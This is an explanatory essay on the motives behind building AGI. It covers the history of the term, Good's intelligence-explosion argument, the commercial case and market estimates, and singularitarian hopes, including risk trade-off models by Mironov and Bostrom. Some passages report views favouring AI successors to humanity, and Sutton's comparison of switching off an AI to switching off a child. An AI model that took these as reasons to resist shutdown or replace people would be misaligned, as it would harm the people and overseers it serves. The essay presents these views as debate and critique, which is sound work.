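# Why AI researchers pursue general intelligence: profit, the singularity, curiosity and rivalry

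## What AGI, the singularity and timelines mean, and how motives are studied

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion but cannot summarise a letter. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made AGI their stated goal, and people working towards it give different reasons. Some want a product that can do any job. Others expect it to transform the world, hope to learn what intelligence is, or fear that a rival will build it first.

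Definitions of AGI vary so widely that two people who both expect it in five years may expect very different things. On a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults at a broad range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. The top of that scale is close to superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher David Chalmers uses a stricter definition in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence is at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

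In December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Models do less well on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. Models with these abilities already count as AGI under some definitions but not others.

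### The founding aim and its second name

Human-level AI was the field's original aim. The researchers who launched AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 started from the conjecture that intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*). In 1965, AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

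Progress was much slower than that. In the early 1970s funding agencies lost patience and pressed researchers for useful applications, and a second wave of enthusiasm collapsed in the late 1980s. By the 1990s many researchers avoided talk of human-level machines because they feared looking like dreamers. They worked on narrower problems, such as speech recognition, where they could check the results and find customers. According to IBM, this approach got much further in chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving than the attempt to build a machine that thinks for itself.

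The term "AGI" is newer than the aim it describes. Its first known user was Mark Gubrud, in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, which a Stack Exchange contributor reproduces, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that can replace human intelligence "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's article only years after he began using the term. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial because it implied that most of their colleagues were not working on real AI. He emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded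 DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other suggestions less, and soon began using it more widely.

### Good's argument and Vinge's horizon

Many people who want AGI expect it to lead quickly to something much more capable. The reasoning goes back to a statistician, I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

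1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is also better than people at designing machines.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so the new one can be better than the first.
4. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and the process repeats.

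Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Chalmers states some premises that Good left implicit. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems. It also shows only what each machine could do, so the explosion happens only if the machines use their abilities and nothing stops them, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, and the designers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the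 next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) adds up to four years. Physical limits would eventually end the doublings, but Chalmers sees no sign that human thought is near those limits.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), accepts that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Defenders of the hypothesis mostly assume faster than exponential growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such curves have misled forecasters before. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated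 world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 only by spending much more on labour and capital, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period.

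Those records come from human researchers, but Good's loop would add machine researchers. The dispute then depends on whether the machines' research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder, and neither side has settled this.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, "our models must be discarded", and people can foresee what follows about as well as animals could foresee human history. He called that point the singularity. Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann using the word in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and AI one of several routes to it, along with computer networks, links between people and computers, and biology.

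A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, either as a date or as probabilities spread over dates. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. These two forecasts are not directly comparable because they concern different events. Vinge's window has four years left. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

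### Gold, ribbon and puzzle

Researchers can expect AGI without wanting to build it. Research on scientists in general offers useful terms for the motives of those who do want to build it. *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization* (2010), by Alice Lam, sorts scientists' motives into gold (money), ribbon (reputation and career) and puzzle (the satisfaction of the work itself), terms borrowed from Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin. Lam interviewed 36 scientists and surveyed more than 700 at five British research universities, asking why they worked with industry.

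One person can hold all three motives. A professor who spoke to Lam about hard industrial problems said that "the rewards that come with it can be intellectual, academic as well as financial", which correspond to puzzle, ribbon and gold. Lam also counts the wish to be useful to society as a puzzle motive, because it needs no outside reward. For AGI, that category is arguably too broad, because it would group a researcher who hopes to end disease with one who simply enjoys the mathematics.

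### What people say, what they do and what their claims do

The simplest way to study motives is to ask people or organisations why they do their work, and the reasons they give are called stated motives. Among scientists with industrial links in Lam's survey, personal income ranked last. Only 27 per cent called it an important or very important motive, compared with 83 per cent for research funding and 59 per cent for intellectual curiosity. Lam suspects that some of them understated how much money mattered. In interviews, one company founder suggested that his wife might give a different answer, and several scientists joked about school fees and mortgages.

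Researchers also give different motives to different audiences. For *Optimists at Heart* (2022), Michael Cook surveyed researchers who work on AI for games. He received only 27 responses, so he calls the numbers anecdotal. Respondents rated personal interest highest as a motive, at 4.7 out of 5, and commercialisation lowest, at 1.93. Yet none of the published papers he examined mentioned personal interest. Papers often promised to cut costs for game developers, but Cook had seen none that justified the claim that automation saves time or money.

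A second method looks for revealed motives, the reasons that people's actions suggest. This evidence is strongest when acting on a stated motive means giving something up, as when a scientist turns down a much better salary to keep working on a problem. Lam's data allow a partial check of this kind, because she compared scientists who had patented, licensed or started companies with those who had only collaborated with firms. Personal income, last in the overall ranking, was the factor most strongly associated with commercial activity, ahead of the wish to apply knowledge and well ahead of research funding. The comparison still relies on people's own ratings, and it doesn't show whether the interest in money came before or after the commercial activity.

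Conduct can also be misleading evidence of motive, because people do the same thing for different reasons. Founding a company, for example, does not always show that a scientist wants to get rich. Of the founders and company affiliates in Lam's survey, only a fifth identified with commercial exploitation as their main orientation, and nearly a third held that universities and industry should remain distinct. Some had gone into business because they were desperate for research money.

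The third method studies the effects of a claim rather than what the speaker was thinking. It comes from the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies. In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Nik Brown and Mike Michael describe it as a move from looking into the future to looking *at* the future, that is, at how people use pictures of the future to gather resources and coordinate their work. They argue that expectations matter most when a technology has yet to prove its use but still needs investment. Their case was the transplanting of animal organs into people, but the description fits AGI well.

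When someone describes a future that investors, recruits and officials find credible, these people commit money or careers to it, which makes that future more likely. Scholars call such expectations "performative" because they help to attract the allies a project needs, as Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) explains. Harro van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) argues that promises also turn into requirements, because once enough people have acted on a promise, those who work in the field have to deliver it.

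Dayna Jeffrey, in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (2025), applies this approach to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. She draws on interviews with transhumanists, engineers and scientists to argue that even very speculative visions influence research priorities and funding. Interviews are better evidence of how people explain this influence than of how much it changed funding.

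None of this requires the speaker to be insincere. A founder who is certain that AGI will arrive in five years can give the same speech as one who privately doubts it, and investors may respond to both in the same way. A promise also doesn't guarantee its own fulfilment. Brown and Michael point out that many predicted futures never arrived, and that such failures can badly damage a profession's reputation and funding. This happened to AI in the early 1970s, when funders turned to applied work less than halfway through the twenty years Simon had predicted.

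## The commercial case for building AGI

Companies that make the commercial case for AGI argue that it would cut costs, because one general model can do thousands of tasks that would otherwise each need a separate program. They also expect to earn some of the money employers now spend on wages, which is far more than employers spend on software.

### One model or many

The claim about costs depends on spreading one large expense over many uses. In an invented example, a narrow model does one task and costs $5 million to build, while a general model costs $2 billion, plus $1 million to fit it to each task. For *n* tasks, the narrow models cost $5*n* million and the general model costs $(2,000 + *n*) million. The totals are equal when 4*n* = 2,000, or at 500 tasks.

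| Tasks | Cost of narrow models | Cost of one general model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $0.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 500 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2,000 | $10 billion | $4 billion |

The general model can also do work that nobody would build a narrow model for. Suppose the customers for a small task would pay $3 million in total. A company that built a narrow model for that task would lose $2 million, while a company that already owned the general model would gain $2 million.

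The general model's advantage shrinks if narrow models get cheaper. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist quoted in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026), thinks this could happen as more companies adopt industry-specific models built on cheap open-source systems. If that cut the cost of a narrow model in the example from $5 million to $1.5 million, the general model would save only $500,000 per task and need 4,000 tasks to break even. It would need even more if it also cost more to run than a small model.

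### The wage bill as a market

Companies that want to raise money often publish a "total addressable market", the yearly revenue they would have if they captured every possible sale. A software company might count what its customers spend on software. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, added up human wages instead. According to LatestLY, Mechanize's figures are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

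Anthropic used a similar measure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It estimated that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. In the filing, Anthropic describes the near-term opportunity as making those workers more productive. Brunicki was blunter, telling Nolan that the market for products that do a person's work from end to end is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

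Even a tiny share of a market this large is a huge business. One per cent of $60 trillion is $600 billion a year. Nolan reports that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. That is about 0.16 per cent of $40 trillion.

Many analysts distrust such totals. Before the filing, the Wall Street Journal reported an estimate of more than $30 trillion, which the technology analyst Fred Hickey called absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. In 2019 Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion by counting the mileage of all the world's private cars and public transport. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and to make their own forecasts from the company's contracts and planned products. He thinks small investors are more likely to take the figure literally.

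A more basic problem is that the wage bill measures what work costs while people have to do it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages in that world move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If $2,000 of computing can replace a job that pays $60,000, and several companies offer it, the price of the work should fall towards $2,000, with customers keeping most of the difference. At that ratio, a $60 trillion wage bill becomes a $2 trillion market, unless lower prices lead people to buy much more work.

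The $2 trillion would be revenue, and competition could remove most of the profit. *AGI companies won’t profit from AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that laboratories with similar hardware and data will end up with nearly identical systems, and that such products rarely sell for more than they cost to provide. In the comments, the author says the claim applies only in the long run and concedes that the data laboratories collect after AGI might still bring investors a large return. The commercial case for any one company therefore depends on staying ahead of its rivals or having something they can't copy.

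### Earning money on the way

A large future market does not pay for research now, so a company building AGI needs backers who will wait years for a return, unless its long-term research also brings in short-term profits. Baum (2017) calls the latter "profit-R&D synergy" in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which examined 45 projects trying to build AGI. With this synergy, each model earns money that helps pay for a more general one, which can do more tasks and earn more. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, include this loop in their simulations of AI competition because returns from wide use can fund further investment and compound an early lead.

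OpenAI was wary of building a product at first. When Microsoft invested in it in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building one was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology through Microsoft instead.

A year later there was little evidence of strong synergy. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects, 45 of them at for-profit corporations, though only three projects stated profit as a goal. The number of projects at private companies had grown since 2017, which the survey treated as a possible sign of synergy, or possibly just a result of growing interest in AI generally. It concluded that there were "hints" of synergy. It may have missed some because it left out work on deep learning, the technique behind today's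 language models, unless a project said that it was trying to build AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also listed 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. The researchers suspected that some of these projects used the term to attract attention, which suggests that the term had commercial value even for companies with no AGI research.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are much stronger evidence. In the first half of the year, the company took in $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Sales of current models nearly covered its running costs, which included almost $9 billion for computing and infrastructure. In the second quarter it made a small operating profit. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in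 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that this came from the company's rising share value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued.

Synergy on this scale doesn't guarantee that the next step will be profitable. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than twelve years of revenue at July's pace. Revenue would have to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments. He notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. One company's success also doesn't extend to all of them. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic was making its small profit.

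Baum's interest in synergy was partly political. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* summarises his work and notes that AGI research becomes much harder to regulate if it is profitable in the near term. A company that earns billions from each new model has a stronger reason to resist government restrictions than one that loses money on AGI research and would give up little current income.

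### When AGI meant $100 billion

Commerce has also shaped what the term AGI means. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, such as understanding a joke between friends, which a definition based on human thought would include. The economic criterion was not entirely new, since Gubrud's 1997 definition had already mentioned industrial operations. Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement.

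For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through the companies' public statements and press reports. The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined, because OpenAI could gain from reaching it early, while Microsoft could only lose.

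The charter's wording was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This protected the investors, but it is an odd test of intelligence, because the result would depend on prices and competitors as well as on what the system could do. A collection of excellent narrow products might pass, while a model that could do every human job might fail if equally good rivals kept prices close to costs.

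A new agreement in October 2025 weakened the clause. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft was also now free to pursue AGI on its own. AGI still mattered financially, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified that AGI had been reached.

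In April 2026 the companies removed that link too. Microsoft announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. A date and a cap are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees.

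### What companies pay researchers

The scale of the business also explains why a few researchers can earn extraordinary pay. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months, so a researcher who found a way to cut that by 1 per cent would save the company about $90 million.

Top AI researchers were already highly paid when OpenAI was a nonprofit. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax filings reported by The New York Times in April 2018. By mid-2025 the largest offers were much higher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received bonuses of that size. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt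 Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down roughly half that amount.

Only a handful of people receive such offers, and most AI researchers earn far less. The offers are better evidence of what employers expect to gain than of why researchers do the work, since someone who accepts $250 million may also want access to more computing power than any university could provide.

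### The case against 2026 figures

The commercial case requires AI to do work that people now get paid for. The Remote Labor Index measures this fairly directly by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients have paid for and counting how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

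A model that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $100. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. The expected cost is $120 plus $600 times the failure rate:

- At 2.5 per cent success, it comes to $705, so the AI attempt wastes money.
- At 21 per cent, it comes to $594, barely less than hiring the freelancer at once.
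- At 41.3 per cent, it comes to about $472, a saving of a fifth.

At these invented prices, a model is worth trying once it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. In thirteen months the best models went from far below that rate to about double it. Real prices vary by task, and the calculation assumes that the client can reliably recognise bad work.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because they come with a brief and end with something to deliver. An employee has to work out what needs doing and remember what happened last month. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for its own staff's work, which suggests that the 41.3 per cent would not carry over to whole jobs.

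Investors and large technology companies are spending as if demand will be enormous. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) adds up commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle for data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. To recover $3 trillion over ten years, the companies would need $300 billion a year after running costs just to break even. That is 0.5 per cent of the world's wage bill by Mechanize's figure, but more than four times Anthropic's yearly sales at July's pace.

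Such heavy spending is good evidence that these companies expect to sell a lot of AI, but weaker evidence that they want AGI, since the same data centres can run today's models and ordinary cloud services.

Customers have been slower to benefit. McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. AI companies can grow for a while by selling to customers who are still experimenting, but eventually those customers will want results. Supporters of AGI can reply that a more general model would need less adaptation to each business and so pay off sooner. The survey can't test this claim, because it covered companies using current models.

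### Whether useful products need AGI

The obvious commercial objection to building AGI is that a company can make plenty of money from AI without it. Researchers who turned to narrow problems in the 1990s did so partly because they could find customers. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Salesforce, and found none, despite the companies' vast resources. A business that needs software to sort invoices accurately and cheaply gains nothing if that software can also write poetry.

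Advocates of general models answer that customers rarely need only one task done. A bookkeeper sorts invoices, but also telephones a supplier about a missing one and notices when a payment looks strange. Software that does the whole job could save an employer the full salary, rather than only the part that pays for sorting invoices. Many specialised products also already depend on general models. Brunicki expects industry-specific systems to compete with Anthropic, but those systems would start from open-source models that someone else had paid to train.

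This reply supports building more general models, but it doesn't show that anyone has to reach AGI. In the example with 500 tasks, the general model recovers its cost long before it can do most human work. After that, a company that cares only about profit should add abilities as long as each one earns more than it costs. That might lead to AGI, or it might stop well short because the remaining abilities are too expensive or too few people would pay for them.

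An AI that can do AI research could change that calculation. It would be worth far more to its owner than the fees it could earn from customers, because it would also speed up the development of every later model. According to Mowshowitz, having AI improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

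## The singularity as a reason to build AGI

People who expect a singularity have a reason to keep building more capable AI even after extra abilities stop being profitable, because most of what they hope for would come from machines far beyond human ability. They hope such machines will end death, disease and poverty, or become a better form of life than humanity. These ideas spread among roboticists, futurists and members of internet mailing lists long before large companies took an interest.

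### From Moravec to the Singularity Summits

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out much of the programme in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence and that people could join them by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers. He also expected future computers to simulate dead people closely enough to bring them back. The religion scholar Robert Geraci explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that this depends on the idea that a person is a pattern of neural activity, so an accurate replica is as good as the original. Anyone who thinks a copy would be a different person would not count uploading as survival.

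Around the same time, a group in southern California called the Extropians combined similar hopes with libertarian politics. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) describes how they gathered around the philosopher Max More and soon became an international online community. They wanted unlimited lifespans and blamed government regulation for the slow progress of medicine. In the late 1990s, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and put less emphasis on an imminent break with the past. That left room for the singularitarians, who expect a singularity and work to bring it about or make it go well. Most of them expected it by 2050, a view that only a minority of transhumanists shared.

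The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His argument relies on exponential growth. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years and ten-thousandfold in twenty. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole follows a similar curve. He predicts that human and machine minds will merge by 2050, and that people will live far longer and solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

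In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build an AI that could improve itself. He believed at the time that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, so the sooner it arrived the better. Within a few years he concluded that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals even if those goals were disastrous for people. The institute turned to making such a machine safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence to transform the world, so people can agree about how much is at stake and still disagree about whether to build it.

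The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford University in 2006 with support from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The conference introduced people who wanted to build AGI to people with money. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through it. Ben Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, spoke at the Summits and was the institute's director of research for a time. In 2010 he publicly rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers had first proved it safe. He preferred to build early systems and learn about the dangers from them.

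### Three hopes that people run together

The most personal singularitarian hope is to escape one's own death. In a passage that Geraci quotes, Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of dying. Someone with this hope needs AGI to arrive before they die. AGI in forty years would be no use to a 70-year-old, however well it turned out, unless he had his body frozen and could later be revived.

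A broader hope is to end disease and poverty for everyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to produce "cures for all diseases" and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. About 62 million people die every year, so a delay could mean many deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, which matters even to someone who doesn't expect to benefit. But Bostrom accepts that more specialised AI or ordinary medicine could produce effective anti-ageing treatments, in which case people could reasonably wait much longer for AGI.

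Other people want to create minds that will succeed humanity. Moravec wrote that "our artificial progeny will grow away from and beyond us", and thought that people who stayed too long on Earth might be consumed for their materials. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark remembers Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button that turns a child off. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

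Human extinction would be the worst possible failure for someone who wants to cure cancer, but it might be acceptable to someone who wants to create successors to humanity, depending on what those successors were like. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander discusses whether they would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals and whether they would care about art and philosophy. A very intelligent machine that lacked all of these traits might leave nothing of value.

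Few people openly want humanity to be replaced. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor". Vox reports that the organiser, Dan Faggella, told a dissenting speaker that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, also thinks believers are few but says they hold very influential positions.

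### Betting on a cure

The hope of escaping death can make a large risk look reasonable. Mironov (2026) illustrates this in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, a short LessWrong post, with a deliberately simple example that uses invented numbers. In it, AGI could arrive in 3 years with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, or in 15 years, after a pause, with a 5 per cent chance. In either case, if people survive, AGI has a 20 per cent chance of curing all illnesses, including ageing.

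Suppose a person alive in year 3 cares only about the chance of a cure. Let *s* be the probability that this person would live to year 15 without AGI.

- If AGI comes in year 3, the chance of a cure is 0.80 × 0.20, or 16 per cent.
- If AGI comes in year 15, it is *s* × 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 per cent times *s*.

The early date is better when *s* is below about 84 per cent (0.80/0.95). The chance that AGI finds a cure cancels out if it is the same for both dates.

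Mironov compares people aged 30 and 75 but gives no survival odds. The odds in this table are rough figures for Americans.

| Age now | Chance of living from year 3 to year 15 | Chance of a cure, AGI in year 3 | Chance of a cure, AGI in year 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 97% | 16% | 18.4% |
| 75 | 40% | 16% | 7.6% |

The 30-year-old should prefer to wait, while the 75-year-old can double the chance of a cure by choosing the earlier date, at four times the risk of being killed by AGI. The two dates are equally good for someone whose risk of death averages about 1.4 per cent a year over the twelve years, which is typical of Americans in their sixties.

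This comparison ignores the ordinary years of life that people would lose in an early disaster. A 78-year-old has about ten years left on average, so a 20 per cent risk of death reduces that average by two years. When those years are counted, the early date is still better for the older person only if a cure would add more than about 23 years of life.

Mironov also asks readers to suppose that they care only about their own lives, but a 75-year-old may not want to quadruple the risk to their grandchildren. The example assumes, too, that medicine makes no progress without AGI and that a pause would make AGI safer.

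Mironov adds that the people who decide whether to build AGI may have more to gain than everyone else. If AGI obeys its makers, the head of the company that builds it might gain enormous and perhaps permanent power, while an ordinary person would gain only some prosperity, though both face the same risk of death. An earlier post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

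### Bostrom's version

Bostrom treats the question more formally in his paper. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing it is also unsafe, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would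 be a third.

The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, so Bostrom asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. His model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before AGI. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But waiting also brings a 2.5 per cent chance of dying first and missing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. That loss is also 2 points, so waiting gains nothing. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses little more than 1, and it is worth waiting nearly nine years, until the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is under ten years. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because researchers could learn most about safety from the finished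 system.

The constant death rate makes waiting look deadlier than it is. At 1 in 40 a year, only 74 per cent of people would survive twelve years. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, and at 170,000 a day about 745 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population, would die in that time and roughly 91 per cent would survive. Mironov's threshold of 84 per cent falls between the two survival figures, so with his invented risks the early date would give more people a cure in Bostrom's simplified population, but the later date would do so in the real one.

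Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should prefer earlier dates, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would move faster. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Adjusting the model for this caution lengthens the best delay.

Bostrom's largest omission is future generations. He counts only people alive now and leaves the interests of those who might live later to another paper. In 2003 he had shown that counting those people too can justify even a very long delay if it makes extinction less likely. Much of the disagreement about haste therefore comes from the moral question of whether to count future people, which life tables can't settle.

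In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, close to the age at which Mironov's two dates are equally good, and he objects to other people taking that risk with his life.

### What lab leaders say they hope for

The heads of the largest AI companies mostly write about ending disease and poverty. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI says the take-off towards superintelligence has begun. He expects it to feel gradual because people quickly get used to each new wonder. He predicts that in the 2030s intelligence and energy will become extremely abundant, and the world will grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before, even as whole categories of jobs disappear.

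Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, and that lifespans might double. He rejects the idea of an instant singularity, because experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researcher is. His tone was darker in a 2026 essay, quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), where he calls the arrival of such systems "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

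These essays are evidence only of stated motives. They help companies recruit staff and reassure officials, and a chief executive who privately wanted AI to take over from humanity would have good reason not to say so. Still, the essays contain commitments that critics can hold the companies to, especially about who will be in charge.

### Who would be in charge

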